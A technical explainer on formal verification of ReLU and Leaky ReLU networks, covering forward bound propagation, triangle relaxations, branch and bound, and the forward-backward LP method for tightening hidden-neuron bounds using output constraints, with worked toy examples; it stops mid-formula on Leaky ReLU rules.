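# Using output constraints to tighten hidden-neuron bounds in neural network verification

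## Verification queries, neuron bounds and activation phases

Neural network verification is a branch of formal methods, the part of computer science that proves properties of software mathematically instead of testing for them. It starts with a trained network and a requirement that the network should meet on every input in a specified set. The requirement might be that small changes to an image's pixels never change the label a classifier gives it, or that an aircraft collision-avoidance system never reports "clear of conflict" while an intruder is close and on a collision course. Testing can't settle such a claim because there are too many possible inputs. As Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) point out in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, a picture from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, so even with only two values per pixel there are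 2^784 pictures to try.

Most verification tools rely heavily on bounds, which are intervals guaranteed to contain each hidden neuron's value. Narrower intervals make proofs easier. Tools usually compute these intervals by starting from the input set and working forwards through the layers. A smaller group of methods also assumes that the output violates the requirement being verified, and works out which values the hidden neurons could then have.

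### Queries and proofs

A verification query consists of a network, an input region and a negated property. The input region is usually a set of linear constraints, for example that every pixel stays within 0.01 of its original value. The negated property is the output condition that describes a violation. If the property is "class 7 scores higher than class 2", the negated property is "class 2 scores at least as high as class 7". The solver has to decide whether any input in the region produces an output satisfying the negated property. If so, the query is satisfiable and that input is a counterexample; otherwise, the query is unsatisfiable.

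A property holds for every input in a region exactly when no input in the region violates it, so an unsatisfiable answer proves the property. In *Scalable Verification of GNN-Based Job Schedulers*, Wu, Barrett and colleagues (2022) state that the constraints describing the network and its inputs imply the property if and only if they have no solution when combined with the negated property. This proof doesn't rely on sampling, but it does rely on the solver being correct, and rounding can make the solver incorrect. Singh and colleagues describe two earlier tools as unsound for floating-point arithmetic, the finite-precision arithmetic that real networks use. As a safeguard, the open-source verifier Marabou can attach to an unsatisfiable answer a proof that a separate checker checks step by step, as Wu, Isac and colleagues (2024) describe in *Marabou 2.0*.

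Many properties have several parts. A ten-class classifier that should always output "7" can output any of nine wrong classes, so its negated property is nine conditions joined by "or". The simplest approach is to run a separate query for each condition, and the property holds only if all nine are unsatisfiable.

### Phases and case splits

Each hidden neuron first computes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, plus a constant. This is its pre-activation value, z. It then applies an activation function, which gives the post-activation value, a. The most common activation function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), a = max(0, z). Its graph has two straight pieces, and the piece that a neuron is on is the neuron's phase. In the active phase z ≥ 0 and a = z; in the inactive phase z ≤ 0 and a = 0. (At z = 0 the two agree.)

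Verification is hard because the phases of the ReLUs are unknown. If they were all known, the network would reduce to a single linear function, and linear constraints can be solved in polynomial time. A bound can sometimes determine a neuron's phase. *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks* (2020) gives the example of a ReLU whose pre-activation value is at least 3, which can only be active. Such a neuron is fixed. A neuron whose bounds allow both phases is unfixed, and the solver may have to try each phase in turn, which is called a case split.

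Splitting on the phases of n ReLUs can produce 2^n combinations, and Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) report in *Reluplex* that solvers which enumerate the cases naively run into this growth in practice. The aircraft collision-avoidance networks they verified have 300 ReLUs each, which would mean about 2 × 10^90 combinations. They also show that the verification problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. However, their own algorithm delays splitting for as long as it can, and on these networks it could ignore or discard many of the ReLUs, which made it possible to prove several properties. Each neuron whose bounds fix its phase in advance halves the worst-case number of remaining combinations.

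### Forward bounds

Forward bounds are bounds computed from the input region, without the output property. A very small network shows how they arise. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each anywhere between −1 and 1, and two hidden ReLUs with

z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂.

The output is y = a₁ + a₂.

Interval arithmetic is the method that needs the least computation. A weighted sum is largest when every input with a positive weight is at its upper bound and every input with a negative weight is at its lower bound. It is smallest when these bounds are swapped. For z₁, the minimum is −1 + (−1) = −2 and the maximum is 1 + 1 = 2. For z₂, the minimum is −1 − 1 = −2 and the maximum is 1 − (−1) = 2. Both intervals are [−2, 2], so both neurons are unfixed. After the ReLU, a₁ and a₂ each lie in [0, 2], and y lies in [0, 4].

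The intervals for z₁ and z₂ are exact, since each neuron can reach both −2 and 2. The interval for y is twice as wide as it should be because z₁ and z₂ can't both be 2 at once, as Zelazny, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain with the same pair of neurons in *On Optimizing Back-Substitution Methods for Neural Network Verification*. Reaching z₁ = 2 takes x₁ = x₂ = 1, which makes z₂ = 0. The true maximum of y is 2, because y = 2x₁ when both neurons are active, and y equals the active neuron's z when only one is. Interval arithmetic doesn't account for the inputs the two neurons share, and in a deep network this kind of loss of precision builds up from layer to layer.

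### The triangle relaxation

Keeping track of shared inputs takes linear relations between neurons, and an unfixed ReLU isn't linear. The standard way round this is to replace the bent graph of the ReLU with the smallest convex region that contains it. Suppose z lies between l and u, with l below 0 and u above 0. The region is then

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The first two inequalities follow from a = max(0, z). The third keeps a on or below the straight line joining the ends of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). The ReLU is convex, so its graph never rises above that line between those points. The three inequalities enclose a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) builds a verifier on this relaxation.

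The triangle's area is −l·u/2, so tighter bounds improve the relaxation even when they don't fix the neuron's phase. With l = −2 and u = 2, the area is 2, and lowering u to 1 halves it. If either bound reaches 0, the triangle collapses onto one linear piece of the ReLU and the relaxation is exact.

DeepPoly, the method of Singh and colleagues, and CROWN use these lines to carry linear expressions through the network instead of plain intervals. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced CROWN in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. Each neuron gets one linear upper bound and one linear lower bound in terms of earlier neurons. To bound a later neuron, the method substitutes these expressions backwards, layer by layer, until only the inputs remain, and then puts in numbers. In the small network the upper line is a ≤ z/2 + 1 for both neurons.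 Adding the two gives y ≤ (z₁ + z₂)/2 + 2, and since z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁, this is y ≤ x₁ + 2 ≤ 3. The x₂ terms cancel, which cannot happen with intervals, and the bound drops from 4 to 3. Although the substitution runs backwards, these are still forward bounds because it does not use the output property. For the lower bound the method keeps just one line, which in DeepPoly is either a ≥ 0 or a ≥ z, whichever encloses less area. Keeping both could double the number of expressions for every neuron in a sum. Using only one keeps the method fast, and Zhang and colleagues bounded networks of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

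A linear program (LP) can keep all three sides of every triangle. An LP minimizes or maximizes a linear function under linear constraints. The constraints here are the input bounds, the weighted sum for each neuron and the triangle for each unfixed ReLU. A fixed ReLU contributes its exact line, a = z or a = 0. The solver can minimize and maximize a chosen neuron's value to get a lower and an upper bound, which takes two LPs per neuron. It can also add the negated property to the constraints and check whether any solution remains.

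If no solution remains, the query is unsatisfiable, because the relaxed constraints allow everything the real network can do. If a solution does remain, the query may still be unsatisfiable, because the relaxed constraints also allow values the real network cannot produce. For example, take the property y < 2.5, whose negation is y ≥ 2.5. The LP has a solution at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, where z₁ = z₂ = 1 and the triangles allow a₁ = a₂ = 1.5, so y = 3. The real network outputs 2 on that input, so the LP solution is an artefact of the relaxation and the query remains open.

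With the same values of l and u, an LP bound is never looser than a DeepPoly bound, because DeepPoly uses a subset of the LP's constraints. In this network, both methods happen to give y ≤ 3. But in tests by Zhang and colleagues on small networks, solving LPs for every neuron took orders of magnitude longer than running CROWN.

### Branch and bound

When the relaxation does not settle a query, complete solvers (those that always reach an answer, given enough time) split it into cases and compute bounds in every case before splitting further. This method is called branch and bound, and *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) describes Reluplex as a special case of it.

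The query y ≥ 2.5 shows how the bounds reduce the number of cases the solver must check. The solver starts by splitting on the first neuron. If that neuron is inactive, then a₁ = 0 and y = a₂ ≤ 2, so the solver rules out this case without splitting on the second neuron. If it is active, then a₁ = z₁, and the relaxation of the second neuron still allows y = 3 (at x₁ = x₂ = 1), so the solver has to split again. Then y = 2x₁ ≤ 2 if the second neuron is active, and y = z₁ ≤ 2 if it is inactive. The property therefore holds, and the solver needed to check only three cases instead of four.

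Ruling out one case in four saves little, but the same step near the top of a large search tree removes far more cases. When an LP with only some of the phases chosen has no solution, Ehlers's solver rules out every extension of that partial choice. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) describes how solvers also recompute bounds after each split to limit the tree's growth. Better bounds therefore reduce the search both by fixing the phases of neurons that would otherwise need a split and by closing cases earlier.

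### Leaky ReLU

Some networks use the Leaky ReLU, a = max(αz, z), where α is a small positive number below 1. It matches the ordinary ReLU for positive z but has slope α, not 0, for negative z. The job scheduler that Wu, Barrett and colleagues verified has Leaky ReLUs, and their worked example uses α = 0.1. A Leaky ReLU also has two phases, and a neuron whose phase is not fixed is again bounded by a triangle. The triangle's lower bounds are a ≥ αz and a ≥ z, and its upper side runs from (l, αl) to (u, u).

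Unlike an ordinary ReLU, the Leaky ReLU can be inverted, which is important for reasoning from outputs towards inputs. If a is positive then z = a, and if a is negative then z = a/α. With α = 0.1, for example, a ≤ −0.05 implies z ≤ −0.5. An ordinary ReLU maps every z ≤ 0 to a = 0, so even the exact value of a can't show how far below zero z lies. A positive lower bound on a does still carry over to z unchanged.

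### What forward bounds leave out

Forward bounds do not depend on the property being checked. In the small network, z₁ gets the interval [−2, 2] whether the negated property is y ≥ 2.5, y ≥ 1.9 or y ≤ −1. But the solver searches only for violations, and the inputs that could produce one may occupy a small part of the input region.

Some inputs satisfy the output constraint y ≥ 1.9. If z₁ is negative, the first neuron contributes nothing, so z₂ must be at least 1.9. That means x₁ − x₂ ≥ 1.9, and since x₂ ≥ −1, x₁ + x₂ can't fall below −0.1. Every input that violates the property therefore has z₁ in [−0.1, 2]. Using that interval in the triangle relaxation would shrink the triangle's area from 2 to 0.1. This calculation uses the exact network, which is practical only at this size, and a method that relies on relaxations may tighten the bound much less.

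Most verifiers don't use output constraints to tighten hidden-neuron bounds. Wu and colleagues, in the scheduler paper, observe that forward analysis typically computes each layer's bounds without using the output condition. Ehlers was an early exception. He added the property to his LP before tightening the bounds on each neuron, and noted that this made them tighter. Marabou 2.0 runs DeepPoly/CROWN by default, but its seven bound analyses also include a forward-backward analysis, whose backward pass uses linear programs to carry the negated property from the output layer towards the input.

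## How the backward pass works with linear programs

### Conditional bounds

For the small network with z₁ = x₁ + x₂, z₂ = x₁ − x₂ and y = a₁ + a₂, every input with y ≥ 1.9 has z₁ in [−0.1, 2]. This interval is a conditional bound, meaning it only has to hold for inputs that satisfy the negated property, y ≥ 1.9. The input x₁ = x₂ = −1 gives z₁ = −2, which is outside the interval, but the bound is still correct because this input gives y = 0 and so doesn't violate the property.

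Shmuel and Katz formalize the idea. They call a set of constraints on a network's hidden values a lemma derived from the query if every violating input satisfies it. A violating input is one in the input region whose output is in the unsafe set. Forward bounds also meet this definition, since they hold for the whole region. Conditional bounds can be narrower because they only have to hold for violating inputs.

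A corollary states that if no input can satisfy the lemma's constraints, the query is unsatisfiable, which proves the property. Suppose the analysis finds that every violation needs z ≥ 1.2 at some neuron, but the forward bounds show that z never exceeds 1. These intervals don't overlap, so no input violates the property. When a property is true, any interval is a correct conditional bound, even the empty one, because there are no violating inputs to exclude. The analysis narrows the intervals to try to make one empty. If none is empty at the end, the query remains open.

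Conditional bounds cover only the values a neuron takes on inputs that satisfy the output constraint, so a solver can't reuse them for a different property. If it kept z₁ ≥ −0.1 from the query y ≥ 1.9 and then searched for inputs with y ≤ 0.5, it would miss the counterexample x₁ = x₂ = −1. A solver can safely reuse forward bounds as long as the input region stays the same.

The same caution applies to a negated property made of several conditions joined by "or". Bounds computed for "class 2 scores at least as high as class 7" may not hold for inputs that the network mistakes for class 3. An interval that covers every kind of violation must contain the interval for each condition, so it may be no narrower than the forward bound. In the small network, inputs with y ≥ 1.9 have z₁ in [−0.1, 2] and inputs with y ≤ 0.5 have z₁ in [−2, 0.5], which together cover the forward interval [−2, 2].

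### Earlier uses of output constraints

Working back from a constraint on a result to tighten a variable's range predates neural network verification. In the 1990s, researchers in global optimization were already propagating intervals backwards through a formula, from its value to its variables. In 2017, Ehlers's verifier included the property being verified in an LP over the network.

Grimstad and Andersson (2019) came to the idea from optimization. They used ReLU networks as surrogates for other models inside larger optimization problems. Such a problem can restrict the network's outputs, and they used those restrictions to tighten the bounds on its neurons. They needed tight bounds because they encoded each ReLU with a binary variable and constants taken from the neuron's bounds, and the encoding's efficiency depends on how tight those constants are.

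In 2020, Urban and colleagues published a method for verifying fairness properties. As Wu and colleagues describe it in the scheduler paper, a forward analysis first partitions the input region, and a backward analysis guided by the output condition then tries to prove the property for every activation pattern in the region. Wu and colleagues wanted a more general method that would work with different ways of representing bounds and would not depend on one type of property.

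They also distinguish their approach from methods that use the output condition only to choose the slopes of the relaxation lines. Those methods select the forward bounds most useful for a given property, but they don't impose the negated property as a constraint, so their bounds still hold for every input in the region.

### The forward-backward algorithm

Wu and colleagues designed their algorithm for Decima, a neural network that decides which task a computing cluster should run next. In their tests, Decima has 140 layers when written as an ordinary layered network, counting weighted sums and activations separately. They argue that the imprecision of forward analysis can grow exponentially with depth, which makes forward bounds less useful on a network this deep.

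For each layer the algorithm stores forward bounds and backward bounds. The backward bounds initially allow everything. The algorithm then repeats the following round.

1. In the forward pass, it carries bounds from the input region through the network. At each layer it does the usual calculation twice, starting once from the previous layer's forward bounds and once from its backward bounds, and intersects the two results. In the first round the backward bounds have no effect, so this is an ordinary forward pass.
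2. At the output, it intersects the forward bounds with the negated property. If nothing remains, the property holds and the algorithm stops.
3. In the backward pass, it works from the output towards the input. For each neuron in a layer it solves two LPs, which give the smallest and largest value the neuron can take if the output violates the property.
4. It intersects each new interval with the bounds already stored for that neuron. An empty result again proves the property.

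If the rounds end without a proof, the algorithm passes the query and all the bounds it has found to a complete solver. For Leaky ReLU networks, this solver uses a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), an LP in which some variables must be whole numbers. The whole-number variables can represent the choice of phase exactly, so the MILP can find a counterexample or prove that there isn't one.

The LP for a neuron in layer ℓ covers only the part of the network from that layer to the output:

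minimize or maximize the neuron's value, subject to

- the exact weighted sums in later layers,
- a linear relaxation of each activation in later layers,
- the intervals already known for the neurons involved,
- the negated property.

The formal description uses intervals from the layers after ℓ. The worked example in the paper also includes the forward interval of the other neuron in layer ℓ. Without that interval, the LP may have no minimum. For example, if a violation requires a₁ + a₂ ≥ 2.5 and nothing limits a₂, a₁ can be as small as we like.

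The backward pass stops at the first hidden layer and leaves the input region as it was. Every forward pass therefore starts from the same inputs, and the output property affects it only through the hidden layers' backward bounds. (DeepSRGR, a method from 2021, does refine the input region.)

The framework accepts several ways of representing forward bounds, from plain intervals to general polyhedra. In their implementation, Wu and colleagues used DeepPoly for the forward pass and Ehlers's triangle relaxation, adapted to Leaky ReLU, for the linear programs.

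### One round by hand

We can show a complete round on the small network with the property y < 2.5, which the forward LP couldn't prove. Its negation is y ≥ 2.5. The forward pass gives z₁ and z₂ in [−2, 2], a₁ and a₂ in [0, 2], and y ≤ 3.

The backward pass first restricts y to [2.5, 3]. It then bounds a₁ by solving

minimize a₁ subject to a₁ + a₂ = y, 2.5 ≤ y ≤ 3, 0 ≤ a₂ ≤ 2.

The minimum of a₁ is 2.5 − 2 = 0.5. The maximum is 3, but the forward bound a₁ ≤ 2 is tighter, so the intersection is [0.5, 2]. By symmetry, a₂ gets the same interval.

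A ReLU with a positive output must be active. Both neurons are therefore active for every violating input, so a₁ = z₁ and a₂ = z₂, and both z₁ and z₂ lie in [0.5, 2]. The next forward pass can use these equations in place of the triangles. It gives y = z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁ ≤ 2, which contradicts y ≥ 2.5, so the property holds. One backward pass replaces the three cases that branch and bound needed to prove the same property.

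The calculation needs to apply the fixed phase before it bounds the pre-activation values. With the original triangle still in place, the LP for z₁ would only give z₁ ≥ −1, because the point z₁ = −1, a₁ = 0.5 lies on the triangle's upper side. Similarly, Wu and colleagues observe that once a Leaky ReLU neuron's interval lies on one side of zero, its activation function is linear there and DeepPoly can represent it exactly, which makes the next forward pass much more precise.

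For the negated property y ≥ 1.9, the same procedure does not tighten the bounds. The second neuron can reach a₂ = 2 by itself, so the LP allows a₁ = 0, and the interval for z₁ stays at [−2, 2]. This is partly because the LP starts at the hidden layer, so it includes the bounds of −2 and 2 on z₁ and z₂ but not their dependence on the same inputs, x₁ and x₂. An LP over the whole network, including the input layer, would give a tighter bound. The two triangles give y ≤ x₁ + 2, so y ≥ 1.9 requires x₁ ≥ −0.1, and since x₂ ≥ −1, z₁ is at least −1.1.

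| Negated property y ≥ 1.9 | Lower bound on z₁ |
|---|---|
| Forward bounds | −2 |
| Backward LP from the hidden layer to the output | −2 |
| LP over the whole network, with triangles | −1.1 |
| Exact network | −0.1 |

Leaving out the earlier layers makes the LPs smaller but discards relations between neurons. The backward pass accounts for those layers only through the intervals stored during the forward pass.

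### Why the bounds are sound

The proof needs to show that no pass excludes a violating input. Suppose such an input exists, and suppose the bounds found so far contain all the values the network computes on it. In the forward pass, the previous layer's values then lie within both the forward and the backward bounds of that layer. Both calculations are sound, so their results contain the next layer's values, and so does their intersection.

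A violating input's output satisfies the negated property by definition, and its values in the last hidden layer satisfy the exact weighted sums that lead to the output. Its values at an activation layer satisfy the relaxed constraints because the relaxation contains the activation's graph between the current bounds. Wu and colleagues continue this induction backward one layer at a time. When the pass reaches layer ℓ, the violating input's values are a feasible solution of the LP, so the neuron's true value for that input lies between the LP's minimum and maximum.

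The stored bounds initially allow every value, so the assumption holds at the start, and every pass preserves it. If an interval becomes empty, no violating input exists. Because the bounds never remove a counterexample, they are also safe to give to a complete solver when the query turns out to be satisfiable.

The proof assumes that each LP bound is correct, but a floating-point LP solver returns an approximate optimum. An implementation therefore has to allow for numerical error before relying on a bound that only just excludes a value.

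Wu and colleagues also prove that the backward bounds never get looser. This follows from step 4, because intersecting an interval with another can't widen it. For the forward pass, they prove that the combined calculation is at least as precise as the ordinary one starting from the same bounds.

The words "the same bounds" matter for DeepPoly because a narrower starting interval can give it a looser result. If z lies in [−2, 1], DeepPoly uses the lower line a ≥ 0. If the interval shrinks to [−0.5, 1], the line a ≥ z encloses less area, so DeepPoly switches to it, and the lower bound on a falls from 0 to −0.5. The algorithm avoids losing information this way by storing the backward bounds, which lie within that round's forward bounds after each backward pass and can only tighten in later rounds.

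### When to stop

More rounds can't loosen the backward bounds, but they may keep tightening them for a long time. Wu and colleagues note that their framework isn't guaranteed to reach a fixed point, where another round would change nothing. Repeated interval tightening has this problem in general. For example, suppose p and q lie in [0, 1], with p ≤ q/2 and q ≤ p. The first constraint lowers the upper bound on p to 1/2, and the second then lowers the upper bound on q to 1/2. Each further round halves both bounds, so they never reach the only solution, p = q = 0.

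For networks with piecewise-linear activations, such as Leaky ReLU, Wu and colleagues therefore stop after a round that fixes no new phases. They report that this usually happens within six rounds. The analysis always ends because there are only finitely many neurons to fix.

Under this rule, tighter bounds lead to another round only if they fix a neuron's phase. With the negated property y ≤ 0.5 in the small network, the backward pass lowers the upper bounds on z₁ and z₂ from 2 to 0.5. The area of each triangle falls from 2 to 0.5, but each neuron can still be either active or inactive, so the analysis stops. Another round wouldn't have helped here, but it might in a deeper network, where a narrower triangle in one layer can lead to a fixed phase in another.

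### Cost

If a network has q neurons, a full backward pass solves at most 2q LPs. Wu and colleagues state the cost as

O(q · LP(p, q)).

The second factor is the time needed to solve one LP with q variables and p constraints. Each LP takes polynomial time, so a round does too, unlike a search over phases in the worst case. The forward pass adds little time. It does the ordinary calculation twice and then an intersection, which takes less time than the calculation for most representations.

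The number of LPs can still be very large. In the Decima queries with ten jobs, the median network had 10,997 Leaky ReLUs. Bounding just their pre-activation values would take about 22,000 LPs per backward pass, and bounding the post-activation values would take about as many again. The LPs also grow toward the input, from a few layers near the output to nearly the whole network for the first hidden layer.

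Neurons in the same layer don't depend on each other's new bounds, so a multi-core computer can save time by solving their LPs in parallel. The pass can also save time by skipping some neurons, which leaves their old bounds in place. Wu and colleagues refined every neuron and found that the extra time was usually worthwhile on queries that would otherwise have needed a long search.

### Residual connections

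In a simple layered network, the order of the backward pass is clear. Decima is more complicated because one layer can feed several others through residual connections, which add an earlier layer's values to a later layer's result. Decima represents a set of jobs as a graph of computing stages and summarizes each stage as a list of numbers called an embedding. To compute an embedding, it combines the embeddings of neighbouring stages and then adds the stage's own features.

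Wu and colleagues refine a layer only after they have refined every layer that uses its output. To get this order, they treat the network as a graph, with an arrow from each layer to the layers it feeds, and visit the layers in post-order. If layer A feeds B and C, and B also feeds C, the order is C, B, A, so the pass can use the new bounds for both B and C when it refines A.

### Negated properties with several conditions

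The algorithm requires the negated property to be a set of linear constraints that must all hold. If the negated property instead joins conditions with "or", running the algorithm separately for each condition can mean solving thousands of LPs again, so Wu and colleagues added a way to check several conditions at once.

The algorithm relies on Decima computing every stage's score by applying the same small network to that stage's embedding. In a simplified example where each embedding is a single value, the aim is to prove that stage 1 scores higher than stages 4, 5 and 6. Forward analysis places the embeddings of those three stages in [−2, 2], [−1, 3] and [3, 5]. The algorithm replaces the three stages with one artificial stage whose embedding can be anything in [−2, 5], which contains all three intervals. If stage 1 always scores higher than the artificial stage, it also scores higher than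 the three real ones, so one analysis is enough instead of three.

The wider interval makes the proof harder, and the proof may fail only because of a value that lies between the real ones. When the proof fails, the algorithm finds the stage whose removal shrinks the interval most and checks that stage separately. Here it removes stage 6, which leaves [−2, 3] for the other two. An ordinary image classifier has different final weights for each class, so the method doesn't transfer directly to the nine wrong answers of a digit classifier.

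### The backward pass in Marabou 2.0

Marabou 2.0 includes the algorithm in its Network-level Reasoner, the component that keeps track of the network's layers and computes bounds from them. In the Marabou 2.0 system description, Wu and colleagues list its seven analyses:

1. interval bound propagation,
2. symbolic bound propagation,
3. DeepPoly/CROWN,
4. LP-based bound tightening,
5. forward-backward analysis,
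6. MILP-based bound tightening,
7. iterative propagation.

The last four need an external LP solver. Marabou uses Gurobi, a commercial solver that users have to install before compiling Marabou with support for it. The README in one copy of the Marabou repository gives instructions and mentions a free academic licence. It lists LP relaxation as an option for tightening bounds, but names no setting for the forward-backward analysis. The scheduler paper tested two versions of this analysis, one that does a single round followed by another forward pass and one that continues until a round fixes no phases.

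A standard run of Marabou, with its default DeepPoly/CROWN analysis, doesn't use the backward pass at all. (The method in *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (2023) also uses output constraints, but doesn't need an LP solver.)

The Network-level Reasoner can start only if Marabou can work out the network's layers from the query's constraints. Users don't have to supply the layers, and this automatic step can recover Decima's structure, including its residual connections. If the step fails, none of the seven analyses is available.

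Marabou's default search also differs from the scheduler paper's. In the paper, the forward-backward analysis finishes before Gurobi solves a single MILP that contains the resulting bounds. Marabou 2.0 normally uses its own case-splitting procedure and repeats the selected bound analysis whenever the search reaches a new state. In its optional MILP mode, which is closer to the paper's sequence, Marabou simplifies the query, computes bounds and then gives the whole problem to Gurobi.

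## Which activation phases an output constraint can fix

A backward pass can fix some activation phases much more easily than others, depending on how close the output must be to its upper bound, the sign of the neuron's weight, and whether the calculation includes the network's inputs. Networks with two hidden neurons are enough to show all three effects. The examples below are hand calculations on invented networks unless a paper is named.

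### Four lower bounds on the same neuron

In the small network from earlier, z₁ = x₁ + x₂, z₂ = x₁ − x₂ and y = a₁ + a₂. For the negated property y ≥ 2.5, the backward pass gave both a₁ and a₂ a lower bound of 0.5, which led to a proof without a split.

How much of this a verifier discovers depends on how it bounds z₁.

| Calculation, given y ≥ 2.5 | Lower bound on z₁ | Phase |
|---|---|---|
| Forward bounds | −2 | unfixed |
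| LP from the hidden layer to the output | −1 | unfixed |
| LP over the whole network | −0.5 | unfixed |
| Exact ReLU rule, applied to a₁ ≥ 0.5 | 0.5 | active |

The LP over the whole network gives a tighter lower bound on z₁ than the later-layer LP because the two triangle relaxations together imply y ≤ x₁ + 2. A violation therefore requires x₁ ≥ 0.5, and since x₂ ≥ −1, z₁ is at least −0.5.

Even so, the largest LP doesn't give the best bound on z₁ here. Minimizing a₁ instead of z₁ in either LP would give a₁ ≥ 0.5. Since a ReLU's output equals its input whenever the output is positive, z₁ ≥ 0.5 would follow.

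Solving an LP that bounds only z₁ repeatedly can still show that the neuron is active, because each new lower bound tightens the triangle relaxation for the next solve. Starting from a lower bound of −2, the later-layer LP gives −1, then −0.25, then 0.3125, which is positive, so the neuron is active. A rule that stops the analysis after a round that fixes no new phases would have ended it after the first of these solves.

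The proof doesn't strictly need a fixed phase either. Suppose the verifier has only the whole-network LP's lower bound of −0.5 for both neurons. The upper sides of the new triangles are a ≤ 0.8z + 0.4, and adding them for the two neurons gives y ≤ 1.6x₁ + 0.8 ≤ 2.4, which is below 2.5.

### The last-layer rule

The step from y ≥ 2.5 to a₁ ≥ 0.5 has a general form. Let the output be

y = b + Σ wⱼaⱼ,

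and let a violation require y ≥ t. Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound U on y by putting every neuron with a positive weight at its upper bound uⱼ and every neuron with a negative weight at its lower bound, which is 0 for an unfixed ReLU. The slack is s = U − t. If s is negative, no input violates the property.

On a violating input, y is at most s below U. Each neuron that isn't at its most favourable value adds to that shortfall, and none of them can reduce it, so no single neuron can account for more than s. A neuron with a positive weight accounts for wⱼ(uⱼ − aⱼ), and an unfixed neuron with a negative weight accounts for |wⱼ|aⱼ. This gives

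- aⱼ ≥ uⱼ − s/wⱼ if the weight is positive,
- aⱼ ≤ s/|wⱼ| if the weight is negative.

If the neuron's weight wⱼ is positive, the output constraint fixes the neuron as active whenever the slack s is less than wⱼuⱼ, the most the neuron can add to the output. If the weight is negative, the constraint lowers the neuron's upper bound, but it can fix the neuron as inactive only if s = 0.

Albool and Shoukry (2026), in *BernBRS*, prove a more general version that allows the weighted sum to have a lower limit, an upper limit or both. When several sums involve the same neuron, *BernBRS* intersects the resulting intervals, and an empty intersection proves that no violating input exists. Its networks use polynomial activation functions instead of ReLUs, but this step uses only the weights and the intervals, so it applies unchanged to ReLU networks. At the output layer, the step uses the exact weights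 without any relaxation.

In the small network U = 4, so t = 2.5 leaves a slack of 1.5 and each neuron satisfies a ≥ 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. With t = 1.5 the slack is 2.5, and the rule gives only a ≥ −0.5, which every ReLU output already satisfies. No other method could fix a phase for t = 1.5 either, because the property can be violated with each neuron in either phase. The input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 violates it with both neurons active, and x₁ = 0.8, x₂ = −1 violates it with the first neuron inactive (z₁ = −0.2 and y = 1.8). By symmetry, the second neuron can also be inactive.

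The rule fixes both neurons for every t above 2. The network's true maximum is also 2, so the backward step proves every property of this form that holds, whereas the forward relaxation proves only those with t above 3. In larger networks, the backward step usually won't prove every property that holds.

Calculating the slack from the better forward bound, y ≤ 3, would be unsound. With t = 1.9, the slack would be 1.1 and the rule would give a₁ ≥ 0.9. But x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1 is a violation with a₁ = 0 and y = 2. The rule is derived by measuring the shortfall from the value y would have if all the neurons were at their best values together, and the bound of 3 is lower than that value because they can't be.

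With one output constraint, the LP for a post-activation value in the last hidden layer gives the same answer as this rule, because the LP's only constraints are a box and one inequality. Marabou may apply the rule even without its forward-backward analysis. Wu and colleagues report in their description of Marabou 2.0 that the preprocessor repeatedly propagates bounds over all of the query's constraints, and that a piecewise-linear constraint can become linear in the process and be removed. The output property is one of the query's constraints, so this pass should be able to fix both neurons in the example, which would leave a set of linear constraints with no solution.

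### Why inactive phases are harder to fix

The output of an ordinary ReLU can't show how far below zero its input lies. This leads to a strict limit on LPs that cover only the later layers. Take an unfixed ReLU with z in [l, u], and suppose the LP relaxes each ReLU separately with a triangle. Suppose also that z appears in no other constraint apart from its own interval, and that the LP has at least one solution. Then

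max z = max a ≥ 0.

To prove it, take any solution of the LP and replace z by the value of a, leaving everything else unchanged. The constraint a ≥ 0 still holds, and a ≥ z holds with equality. The upper side of the triangle, a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), reduces to a ≤ u when z = a, which was already true. No other constraint contains z, so the changed point is still a solution. So z can reach any value that a can take. Since a ≥ z, the maximum of z equals the maximum of a, which is never negative.

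Such an LP can prove a ReLU inactive only if it forces a to be exactly 0, which almost never happens. Suppose the relaxation contains a point P where the output is strictly above t, and a point Q (which need not satisfy the output constraint) where a is positive. Because the relaxation is convex, it contains the line segment from P to Q. A small enough move from P toward Q keeps the output above t and gives a point with a > 0. So if a could be positive without the output constraint, adding the constraint forces it to 0 only when the maximum relaxed output is exactly t, and a floating-point solver couldn't rely on a proof with so little margin.

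*Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (2024) proposes stopping an optimization once it settles a neuron's phase, which happens when the lower bound rises above zero during a minimization or the upper bound reaches zero during a maximization. In a later-layer pass over ordinary ReLUs, only the minimizations are likely to stop for this reason. A verifier used only to fix phases could therefore skip the maximizations and solve half as many LPs, but it would miss the tighter upper bounds, which also shrink the triangle relaxations.

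The proof fails if z appears elsewhere in the LP, for example when a skip connection carries z directly to a later layer. If y = a₁/2 − z₁ and z₁ lies in [−2, 2], the constraint y ≥ 1 gives z₁ ≤ −2/3 even with the triangle relaxation, so the neuron is inactive. Constraints that link the inputs and outputs of several ReLUs can have the same effect, because changing one z may violate them. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) adds such constraints to tighten the single-neuron relaxation.

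### Leaky ReLUs

The limit does not apply to a Leaky ReLU because its output can be negative. The lower side of its triangle is a ≥ αz, so if a is at most −m, then z is at most −m/α.

Wu and colleagues show this in the worked example of their scheduler paper, where α = 0.1. Their backward pass limits one neuron's post-activation value to between −0.3 and −0.275. Its pre-activation value is therefore between −3 and −2.75, so the neuron is inactive. Closer to the input, a violation would require a neuron in the first hidden layer to have a value between −7.5 and −1.5, but that neuron's forward bounds are −0.1 and 1, so the property holds.

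Active phases remain easier to fix even so. For a Leaky ReLU with a negative weight, the last-layer rule becomes

a ≤ αl + s/|w|,

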